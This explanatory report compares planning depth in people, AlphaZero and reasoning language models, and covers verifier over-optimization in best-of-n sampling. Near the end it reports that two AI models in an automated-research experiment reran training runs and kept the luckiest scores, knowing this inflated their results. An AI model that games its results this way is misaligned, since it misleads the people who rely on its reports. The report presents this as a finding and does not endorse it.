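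*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) suggests that people may need weeks or months of practice, not just a few days, to form a measurable habit. It also notes that the effect of extra training doesn't always replicate in animals either. Time to think may matter more than practice. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to act fast, but the same people adjusted when they had longer to prepare.

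### Planning a few steps and filling in the rest

A person who is short of time doesn't have to choose between planning everything and planning nothing. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people plan a few steps and use habit to value whatever comes after. They call this "plan-until-habit". The value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

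$$Q(s,a) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{k-1} + \gamma^k\, Q_{\text{habit}}(s', a')$$

where $k$ is the lookahead depth, each $r$ is a reward the person foresees, $s'$ is the situation where planning stops, and $Q_{\text{habit}}(s',a')$ is the stored value of the best-rated action there. This is the form of TD-MPC2's score for a sequence of actions. People learn the stored values from experience, updating them after each action much as the agents on the small map did. With $k = 0$ the choice is pure habit, and with a large enough $k$ it is pure planning.

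Earlier experiments used tasks too short to reveal anything between habit and full planning, so Keramati and colleagues designed one with three stages. A participant first chose between two images, A and B. Each image led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other image's screen 30% of the time. Each second screen offered two more images, each of which led to one end point 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time. Only one of the four end points held a reward at any time, and the reward moved about every five rounds.

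The end points that one screen usually led to were the ones that the other screen led to only rarely. Suppose a participant picks A, lands by a rare transition on B's screen, and then reaches the reward by a second rare transition. Someone acting from habit picks A again, because a reward followed it. Someone who plans one step gives the credit to B's screen and picks B, which usually leads there. Someone who plans two steps works out that A's screen is the better route to that end point and picks A. The full pattern after a rewarded round is:

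| First transition | Second transition | Habit ($k=0$) | One step ($k=1$) | Two steps ($k=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| common | rare | repeat | repeat | switch |
| rare | common | repeat | switch | switch |
| rare | rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

Fifteen students had two seconds for each response and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of one-step and two-step planning, with no pure habit, best fitted the first choice. The group with less time relied more on one-step planning. These participants must have used stored values of some kind, because no reward came at the second screen, and someone who planned one step and counted everything afterwards as zero would have had no reason to prefer either image.

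The groups were small, and the one under time pressure played 500 rounds instead of 350, so extra practice may have contributed to the difference. The result was also less clear for unrewarded rounds, where two-step planning was still stronger in the group with more time but one-step planning was about equally strong in both.

If the model is right, goal-directed control and habit are two ends of a scale, and a person's position on it can change with the time available. Whether someone passes a devaluation test would also depend on how many steps away the change is. A person who plans one step ahead would respond immediately to a change one step away but miss a change two steps away until their stored values were updated.

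Passing the test doesn't prove that an animal searched, either. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, describe an alternative called the successor representation. Here the agent stores a prediction $M(s,s')$ of how often it will visit each later situation $s'$ after $s$, with later visits discounted, and keeps the rewards $R(s')$ separately. The value of a situation is then

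$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

If a food becomes unwanted, only its $R$ has to change, and every value that depends on it changes too, so the agent adapts without looking ahead step by step. An evaluator that stores what will happen separately from how good it is can therefore be more general over goals than one that stores only total value. The agent would still make mistakes if a path were blocked, because its stored predictions of where it will go would be out of date.

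### How people decide how far to plan

Planning one step further is useful only if it might change the decision. Suppose the best plan someone has found is worth 5 and another seems to be worth 4. If one more step of thought would show that the second plan is worth either 2 or 6, with equal probability, they would switch to it half the time and get 5.5 on average, so the extra step is worth 0.5. If it could only show that the second plan is worth 3.5 or 4.5, the step is worth nothing, because they would keep the first plan either way.

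Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, turn this into a rule for plan-until-habit. At each point, the planner extends the line of thought with the highest expected benefit of this kind, and stops when that benefit is less than the average reward the person could otherwise earn in the time it would take. The rule leads to shallower planning under time pressure, when the person could otherwise earn more reward per second. It also predicts a gradual shift to habit with practice, since thinking further is less likely to change a decision once the stored values are reliable. In simulations on a grid, experience also directed the planner's search towards the goal.

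Some evidence suggests that people spend their thinking time in roughly this way. Kuperwajs and colleagues report an analysis of 12.5 million online chess games, in which players thought longer in positions where the engine Stockfish gained more from searching deeply rather than shallowly. The effect was greater in stronger players. Experts at four-in-a-row, a simpler game, also plan more deeply than novices. In an experiment where people traced the most rewarding path through a moving lattice of disks, they coped with the task's demands by looking less far ahead or replanning less often, not by calculating less precisely.

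People may do some of their planning before they have to choose. Brain recordings suggest that one form of step-by-step imagining takes about 800 milliseconds per step, which is longer than Keramati's hurried group had to respond. That group may have planned in advance or used a faster process that takes 40 to 200 milliseconds per step. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite evidence that people also simulate outcomes when they receive a reward and while they rest between rounds.

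Habits may be the stored results of planning. Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019), in *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, give the example of a tourist who works out a metro route on the first visit to a city and reuses it on later visits, until a station closes. Their simulated agent goes back to planning if it recognises that the situation has changed, so its flexibility depends on noticing the change as well as on being able to plan.

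### Byrnes's model of motivation

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a broader account of how a brain could pursue distant goals while judging only one thought at a time. He presents it as his own view and not as a consensus in neuroscience. It has three parts:

- The *thought generator*, roughly the cortex, produces a thought, such as a memory, a plan or a decision to stand up.
- The *thought assessors*, perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, each estimate one consequence of the thought, such as a sweet taste or tears. One of them guesses its *valence*, or how good it is overall.
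- The *steering subsystem*, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and is mostly innate, combines these estimates with signals such as pain and hunger and settles the actual valence.

A thought with high valence persists, brings up further thoughts and can control the muscles. The brain drops a thought with low valence and generates another. Someone who thinks of going to the gym and then of going to a café is comparing the two in sequence.

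Wanting a cake shows how this could produce a long plan. When someone first eats the cake, the steering subsystem gets direct evidence that something good is happening, and the valence predictor learns to score the idea of eating it highly. Weeks later, the idea comes back and scores well, so it persists. The next thought might be of taking a bus to the bakery. Waiting for a bus is not pleasant in itself, but the thought includes getting the cake, so it scores better than the thought of staying at home. If the person remembers that the bakery is closed, the score falls and another thought, perhaps of baking a cake, replaces the plan. Each thought that survives leads to the next, so the person follows a plan of many steps without ever comparing complete plans.

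Until the person eats the cake, the steering subsystem has little evidence of its own and mostly relies on the predictor's guess, but it can also override that guess. For example, an animal that has learned to dislike a very salty taste may seek it out when short of salt, because a separate predictor signals that salt is coming and the steering subsystem detects the need for it. As with the successor representation, predicting the outcome separately from its value lets the animal change its behaviour without a deep search.

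Learned values can take a long time to spread back from a reward. On the small map, each wasted trip corrected the value of only one more cell. Byrnes calculates that if the brain worked in steps of 0.3 seconds, a person would need about 10 million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. His answer to this difficulty is that a single idea can last through the whole plan. "I'm getting lunch" is active in someone's mind both on the bus to the restaurant and when they bite into the sandwich, so the predictor may need only one lunch to connect the two.

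The lookahead depth in this account is small if each whole thought counts as one step, but a single thought can be about an entire afternoon of activity. Byrnes describes the brain as combining reinforcement learning, through which innate drives shape what a person wants, with search, which finds ways to get it.

He concludes that good motives will not appear by themselves in an AI built on the same design. MuZero with a reward fixed at zero would act at random forever and never begin to fight for justice. Anyone building an AI of this design would have to give it innate drives that lead to the motives they want. He also concludes that the steering subsystem can't act as an independent guard. It senses things such as pain and hunger directly, but it doesn't understand the world, and its only information about what a plan involves comes from the assessors' scores. If the thought generator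 produced a plan to alter the steering subsystem, and the plan scored well, the steering subsystem would approve it.

One reader asked Byrnes whether many half-formed thoughts compete in parallel before one becomes the thought that gets judged. If so, much of the selection would happen before the step the model describes. Byrnes accepts that small areas of the cortex can briefly explore alternatives, but doubts that this gets far before one pattern dominates. Research on rats gives some support to the idea that animals imagine options in sequence. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that when a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus sweeps forward along the possible paths.

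Another reader asked whether the steering subsystem helps choose thoughts while it is accepting the predictor's guess. Byrnes agreed that it basically doesn't. So for much of a long plan, learned values alone keep the person following it, and a mistaken value could do so just as well until evidence contradicts it. A third reader doubted that the brain needs separate parts for generating and judging thoughts, since the generator already learns from the steering subsystem's evaluations. A generator trained long enough might produce mostly good thoughts on its own, much as MuZero's policy often played well without search.

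## Four-in-a-row: people, AlphaZero and language models in the same game

The experiments on people used different tasks from the tests of machines, so their depths can't be compared directly. Four-in-a-row is an exception, because researchers have measured how people, AlphaZero and language models plan in it. Two players take turns placing a piece on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line in any direction wins. Players can use any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom of a column. The rules are simple, but the game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions. Depth here is the number of plies, or single moves by either player.

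### A simulated player

Nobody can observe a person's search directly. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, built a simulated player and adjusted it until its moves resembled those of a particular person. Its evaluator is a weighted count of patterns:

$$V(s) = w_0\,(c_{\text{own}} - c_{\text{opp}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,(C\,n_{i,\text{own}} - n_{i,\text{opp}})$$

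The first term compares how close each side's pieces are to the centre. In the sum, $n_i$ counts how often pattern $i$ appears. The four patterns are two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. The first three count only if there is still room to complete the line. The factor $C$ adjusts the weight of patterns belonging to the player to move, because that player can win immediately with three in a row but can still block the opponent's three in a row.

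The search extends the most promising line first. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, scored at 2.3 and 1.8. The simulated player explores the first and finds three replies for White, which lead to positions worth 0.3, 4.8 or 5.2 to Black. White would choose the reply worth 0.3, so the first move's score drops to 0.3 and the search turns to the second, still scored at 1.8.

To make human-like mistakes, the simulated player adds random noise to its scores, discards moves that look poor at first sight, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. It predicted 40.8% of 40 people's moves in games not used to fit it. Observers watching clips of play could tell it from real people only 55.4% of the time. Versions that didn't search ahead, or that never overlooked a pattern, predicted people's moves less well.

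### What people gain with practice

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts search more deeply or recognise patterns better. Kuperwajs and colleagues trace the dispute to 1946, when Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud. Strong and weak players seemed to search in much the same way, but the strong players were better at reconstructing a position from memory. Later studies disagreed about search depth. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, present the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to this debate.

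Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play against computer opponents over five sessions. They estimated each person's planning depth, rate of overlooked patterns, and evaluator quality in each session. Evaluator quality is how closely the pattern scores matched the true result under perfect play. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session and people overlooked fewer patterns, but evaluator quality fell slightly. Playing strength rose by 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute a gain of 36 points to deeper planning, a gain of 46 to fewer oversights, and a loss of about 7 to the poorer evaluator.

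The evaluator may have failed to improve because the newcomers already knew roughly which patterns matter. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, evaluator quality started lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.53 in the laboratory, and improved over 100 games, as did depth and attention. These figures describe accuracy in one game with one goal, so they don't show how general anyone's evaluator is.

Search and pattern recognition may also help each other. In a memory test, experienced players rebuilt the patterns that matter in the game more accurately than novices did. In one example position, 84% of experienced players correctly placed a three-in-a-row, compared with 42% of novices. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing these patterns more clearly lets experts evaluate more positions per second and so search further. Experienced players did plan more deeply while playing slightly faster.

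Extra depth doesn't always make a player stronger. In another experiment, people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned further ahead but didn't play any better. The fitted model suggests that they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

### What AlphaZero gains with training

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on the same game in *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*. The agents' value estimates became more accurate and their searches deeper during training, but improvements in their policy contributed most to their strength.

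AlphaZero's policy also caused much of the increase in search depth. As the policy became more certain, it concentrated the search on fewer moves, so the same number of visits reached further ahead. Late in training, depth contributed less to the agents' strength.

### Reading search trees from written reasoning

Language models that reason before answering write out their deliberation, so researchers can look for evidence of search in the text. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Akcali and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament between 27 language models, with four games between each pair. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the developers provided at most a summary of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues analysed 9,696 full reasoning texts from the other 14.

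GPT-5 turned each text into a tree of the moves the language model had explicitly considered. If the model wrote that it could play in one square, that the opponent would then block in another, and that it could instead play in a third, the tree would have two first moves, one of them with a reply. When a person built the trees by hand for 140 texts, the greatest depth matched GPT-5's in 98.6% of them, and GPT-5 showed no tendency to omit deep moves more often than shallow ones.

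The models' trees were shallow. Averaged over turns, the deepest line in a tree ranged from 1 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 plies for people. In the texts transcribed by hand, about 70% of all the moves considered were candidates for the next move.

However, the two figures come from different methods. The human figure is the length of the best line found by a simulated player fitted to people's moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that it is higher than people's own accounts suggest, and that it falls if the simulated player stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change. They also think people plan only the first few of those moves concretely. The figure for language models counts only moves named in the text. Having people think aloud, as de Groot's chess players did, might make the comparison fairer and would probably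 show a smaller gap.

### Breadth, depth and winning

Language models that built larger trees won more games. A single model, GPT-OSS-120B, also built larger trees and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one.

Chen and colleagues then separated breadth, the number of first moves considered, from depth. Breadth predicted a model's win rate ($p = 0.0025$), but depth did not once they accounted for breadth ($p = 0.82$). This is weak evidence that depth doesn't matter, since there were only 14 models and those that searched widely also tended to search deeply. The reported figures are uncertain enough that an extra ply could help as much as an extra candidate move.

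Breadth might help language models for the same reason that attention helps people. A player who considers more squares is less likely to miss a winning move or a necessary block.

### Does the deeper search affect the move?

A language model could write out a long line of play and then ignore it. To find out, Chen and colleagues tried to predict each model's moves from its own trees. They kept van Opheusden's type of evaluator and compared four ways of using it:

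- *Full tree*: score the ends of the tree and work backwards by minimax.
- *Myopic*: score the position straight after each candidate move and ignore everything deeper.
- *Discount*: mix the two, giving the deeper part a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 at each level.
- *No tree*: score every legal move, whether or not the text mentioned it.

Suppose a language model's written reasoning covers two moves. Move A makes three in a row and scores 6, but the text includes a block by the opponent that leaves a position worth 1. Move B scores 3, and the text includes no reply to it. The myopic rule selects A, by 6 to 3. The full-tree rule selects B, by 3 to 1. The discount rule gives A a score of $6(1-\gamma) + \gamma$, so it selects A when $\gamma$ is below 0.6. If a third move worth 7 were missing from the text, the no-tree rule would select that move.

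The myopic rule gave the best predictions for all 13 language models with enough data. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The full-tree rule did worse the deeper a model searched, and the best value of $\gamma$ was close to zero for every model. In van Opheusden's experiments, by contrast, including a tree search improved the predictions of people's moves.

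The candidate list was informative, especially for language models that considered few moves, because these models made much of their decision when they picked which moves to think about. AlphaZero's policy plays a similar role, but AlphaZero follows it with a deeper search.

An evaluator designed for people might score deep positions badly and so make the full-tree rule look worse than it should. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a more general set of 15 features, which counted every combination of pieces in each line of four squares. The myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for all 13 models, but for three of them the best $\gamma$ was no longer close to zero. It was 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at its high setting, 0.44 at its medium setting, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. These models may make some use of their deeper search.

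The example also shows why the full-tree rule could fail for a player who looks ahead. The rule lowers A's score because of the opponent's block but leaves B's score unchanged, because the text contains no reply to B. A sensible player would expect the opponent to answer B as well. Chen and colleagues tested whether their method could tell the two rules apart on moves they had generated from one or the other, and it could for 12 of the 13 models. That test doesn't cover players who use lookahead in some third way.

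### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also tested cause and effect by editing the reasoning of three language models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and the depth of the moves it mentioned. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the edited text back to the model that had written it, and made it answer almost immediately, with no room to redo the analysis. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision so that the model couldn't repeat it.

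Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the answer in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs that mentioned no move beyond the first, the figure fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Putting back deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference. The results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking show each stage:

| Edit to the reasoning | Turns in which the move changed |
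|---|---|
| Final decision removed | 2.1% |
| Largest branch for a rejected move also removed | 1.2% |
| Whole branch for the chosen move also removed | 32.0% |
| First-step paragraphs of that branch put back | 4.1% |
| Deeper paragraphs put back as well | 3.7% |

The written reasoning therefore affects the move, but the deeper paragraphs are hardly needed when the first-step ones are present. Even with the whole branch removed, this model picked the same move in 68% of turns. It may have relied on its earlier description of the threats on the board, or it may already have been likely to pick that move before writing about it.

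This argument has a gap, however. A paragraph that concludes "this square looks strongest" mentions only a first move, so it counts as first-step analysis even if the model looked several plies ahead to reach that conclusion. Restoring that paragraph would then also restore the result of the deeper search. The experiment shows that a model can do without the text of its lookahead at the end, but the lookahead might still have influenced what it wrote earlier. The move-prediction evidence makes this less likely, since moves shaped by deeper search should have fitted the full-tree rule better.

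### Why ignore lookahead?

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations that could all be true. Transformers may be bad at working values back through a tree when the relevant positions are scattered over a long text. The models may have learned to respond to obvious threats instead of comparing the positions that different lines of play lead to. Or they may give little weight to their predictions of distant positions because those predictions are unreliable.

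The third explanation would make short-sighted choices sensible. If a language model updates the imagined board correctly 90% of the time at each ply, it has the right board after five plies only 59% of the time. Acting on the fifth position could then be worse than ignoring it. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that agents with poor world models did best with short horizons in random planning problems. People see the board, whereas the language models received it as a line of letters and numbers, such as "1WBB5" for one row, which probably makes it harder to track.

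Results from tic-tac-toe suggest that the format of the board matters. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play the game. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn in text characters instead of described in words. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the model chose the matching move only about 57% of the time. Its internal representations mostly encoded whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed, while threats and forks (two threats at once) were much less prominent. Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the models to make better use of what the prompt already stated. In this report's terms, their evaluators weren't general even across different views of the same position. The models in the four-in-a-row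 tournament are far larger, so they may not share this weakness to the same degree.

Language models might also look ahead without writing it down, and the extracted trees would miss this. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) searched for such hidden plans in a range of tasks by decoding information about later reasoning from models' internal states. It also found that models look only a short way ahead, mostly working from one step to the next.

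A player that looks only one move ahead still has some foresight if its evaluator rewards three in a row. But like the one-step agent with learned values on the small map, it will miss a trap that its scores don't reflect. The language models that won more often gave more weight to their own threats relative to their opponents'.

Four-in-a-row is a single game with a fixed goal, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to other tasks. The findings also do not cover the models whose developers withheld the full reasoning, and newer models have since surpassed all 27 models in the tournament. In a small game with clear patterns, choosing good candidate moves and judging each one quickly may be enough to beat most opponents, so training may have done little to encourage deeper search in these models.

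## Reasoning language models: longer search guided by learned judgement

Language models often answer hard problems better when they use more computation before answering. This *test-time reasoning* can take the form of one long text, many separate attempts, or a search that scores partial solutions. All three combine some kind of search with an evaluator, usually a learned one. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily deeper lookahead, though. In four-in-a-row, the deeper lines of play that language models wrote out had little effect on their moves.

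### Three forms of test-time reasoning

A language model can search within one long chain of reasoning. Suppose it has to find a formula for an integral. It tries a substitution, finds after a few lines that the expression is getting messier, and goes back to the original integral to try another method. The evaluator is the model's own judgement, which determines when it abandons a method and when it accepts an answer.

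In the second form, *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes $n$ complete solutions independently. An evaluator scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The evaluator is often a learned *verifier*, a network that predicts whether a solution is correct. It can also be an exact checker, such as a program that differentiates each proposed answer to an integral and tests whether the result equals the integrand.

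The third form is a tree search that scores each step. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use a simple version called step-level beam search. In one of their experiments it works like this:

1. The model writes 64 possible first steps.
2. A verifier scores them, and the program keeps the best eight.
3. The model writes eight continuations of each, which makes 64 candidates again.
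4. The program repeats the second and third steps until the eight remaining solutions are complete.

Yu and colleagues tested two kinds of learned verifier. An *outcome-supervised value model* estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, so it is a value function with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no discount. A *process-supervised reward model* predicts whether each step is correct. This is less informative about whether the solution will succeed, since a correct step, such as rewriting an integral in an equivalent but more complicated form, may not help reach the answer.

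### Where the comparison with tree search fails

A chess engine's search depth is the number of moves it looks ahead, but a chain of reasoning has no equivalent unit. Fifty lines of text might follow a solution through fifty steps or check a single step five times. The chain's length measures how much computation the model used, but it doesn't reliably show how far ahead the model looked.

A chess engine also has a fixed rule for using what it finds, such as working backwards from the leaves by minimax. A language model doesn't have to follow such a rule, so it can write that a plan fails and then choose it anyway. But a chain of thought is more flexible. A failed attempt at the integral may reveal an identity that makes another method work, whereas an engine usually takes little more than a score from each line it explores.

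Best-of-n sampling hardly resembles tree search, because it compares finished solutions and no attempt can build on another. Beam search is closer, but it looks only one step ahead at a time and relies on the verifier to judge what lies beyond, like the one-step agent with learned values on the small map. It also can't return to a partial solution it has dropped, whereas Monte Carlo tree search can go back to a neglected move when the alternatives start to look worse.

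In Millidge's terms, all three forms are direct optimization, because they spend computation on the problem at hand, and most of them rely on an amortised evaluator. The main difference from game engines is the evaluator's breadth. A language model can evaluate a step in a proof, a program or a travel plan, while KataGo's network can only score Go positions. This breadth doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, and a larger search has more opportunities to find steps that the model misjudges.

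### Over-optimization

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a particular wrong answer that the verifier scores above every other answer. Best-of-16 sampling returns this answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,024 returns it 64% of the time. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, best-of-n can only return something the model might have written anyway, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of samples.

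Researchers measure the strength of this selection by how far it moves the distribution of outputs. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given output. Best-of-n selection makes that output $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. With $n = 16$, the top output becomes 16 times as likely, and one in the middle becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs:

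$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is 1.8 nats for $n = 16$ and 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}024$. These figures are exact if no two outputs have the same score and are upper limits otherwise. They don't depend on whether the scores are right, so a bad verifier can shift the output distribution as far as a good one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the classic measurement of how this affects quality. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimized against the imitations. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts. The gains shrink quickly even before the decline, since going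 from 16 samples to 1,024 multiplies the square root of the divergence by only 1.8.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains when the decline happens by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. If half of 16 samples are correct, the highest-scoring correct answer scores 2.4 on average and the highest-scoring wrong one 2.1. If half of 1,000 samples are correct, the averages are 4.0 and 4.6. The verifier gives correct answers higher scores on average in both cases, but a large sample contains a few wrong answers that it badly overrates.

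The wrong answers catch up at roughly

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

samples, where $\mu$ is the average score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and $c$ and $w$ stand for correct and wrong. This is only a rough guide to the scale. In the example it gives about 7, while the two averages actually cross at about 54. But it does show how sensitive the turning point is, because reducing the spread of the wrong answers from 1.5 to 1.25 raises $n^\star$ from 7 to about 3,000. If the correct answers have the larger spread, more samples eventually help, even if the first few do harm.

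At run time, nobody knows which answers are correct. Yano and colleagues therefore fit two bell curves to the samples' scores and assume the curve with the higher average represents the correct answers. They stop sampling early if the formula predicts a decline. This can't help when the verifier gives wrong answers higher scores on average.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n, with a well-chosen $n$, is optimal for producing answers that beat the model's ordinary ones, but that it is still vulnerable to over-optimization. The paper's alternative picks at random among the answers that score above a threshold, so a single overrated answer isn't chosen automatically.

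The problem also occurs outside language models. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies robot planners that, like the one in TD-MPC2, sample many action sequences and favour those with high scores. Their reward model is learned from human preferences, and the planners exploit its errors.

### When guided search falls behind plain repetition

A tree search applies this selection at every step. Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, which simply generates many complete solutions, on school math problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each, and trained verifiers of the same size. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final solution is correct.

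On the school problems, search guided by the process-supervised model had over 20 percentage points more coverage than repeated sampling when each method produced one final solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On the competition problems, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the outcome-supervised model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

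The table gives the advantage of guided search over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one of the two language models. MATH problems range from Level 1 to Level 5, the hardest. For the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left Level 5 out of the training data.

| Problems | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
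| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The loss at 32 solutions grows steadily with difficulty when the outcome model is used, and it is larger still on unfamiliar problems. With the process model, the loss levels off after Level 3 and is about the same on unfamiliar problems. Yu and colleagues suspect that noisy training data with missing labels weakened the process model.

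The comparison gives guided search an advantage, since guided search generates eight candidates per step for every solution it finishes. At 32 solutions, it generated 256 candidates at each step and still did worse than 32 independent attempts.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that search with the outcome model had failed to solve. They completed each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the program had found partial solutions that could have succeeded but had discarded them all. This becomes more likely as solutions get longer. If the verifier has a 95% chance of keeping at least one good candidate at each step, the search has only about a 60% chance of still having one after ten steps.

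Relying less on the verifier helped. When the program chose candidates almost at random, with only a slight preference for high scores, it kept a good one 11.2 points more often on both sets of unfamiliar problems. Looking further ahead also helped despite the weak verifier, but by less. When Yu and colleagues had the program finish each partial solution once and the same verifier score the result, the gain was 6.0 points on the unfamiliar Level 4 problems and 2.5 on Level 5.

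The models were small by current standards, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether larger verifiers would fix the problem. Coverage also assumes that someone can recognise the correct solution among the final ones, which is realistic for formal proofs or programs with good tests. If a learned verifier also had to make the final choice, repeated sampling would lose some of its advantage.

### What an exact checker changes

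With an exact verifier, more attempts can't make the final choice worse. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct, 16 attempts include a correct one 81% of the time, and 44 attempts 99% of the time. The chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect verifier it may fall only polynomially, even when the verifier would eventually pick a correct answer given enough attempts.

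An exact checker also limits how far selection moves the outputs. All passing answers tie, so once the system has found one, extra samples add no further selection pressure. In this example the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, however many samples the system draws.

A proof checker is exact, but it only accepts or rejects a formal proof. It doesn't estimate whether a partial idea is promising, so something else has to guide the search until there is a proof to check. It also checks only the statement it receives, so people must confirm that the statement matches the problem they meant to solve.

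The largest example so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started, using about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 13 million per agent. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and to verify it. Quanta Magazine reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

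OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try various approaches. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used a coding agent to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. This resembles a tree search in which people and models together decide which branches get more effort.

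### A search with a noisy score

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI went much less well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable had seen this method.

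GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, or 35% on a generous reading. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores, which is best-of-n selection applied to noise. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than the method is. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their results.

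The contrast suggests that large searches go furthest when checking for success is reliable and takes few resources. Ten thousand agents may produce many flawed proofs, but an exact final check can reject them all. In the training experiment, each test took many resources and gave a noisy result. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, similarly argues that reasoning models in general can automate a field if they already know enough about it and the field provides exact feedback.

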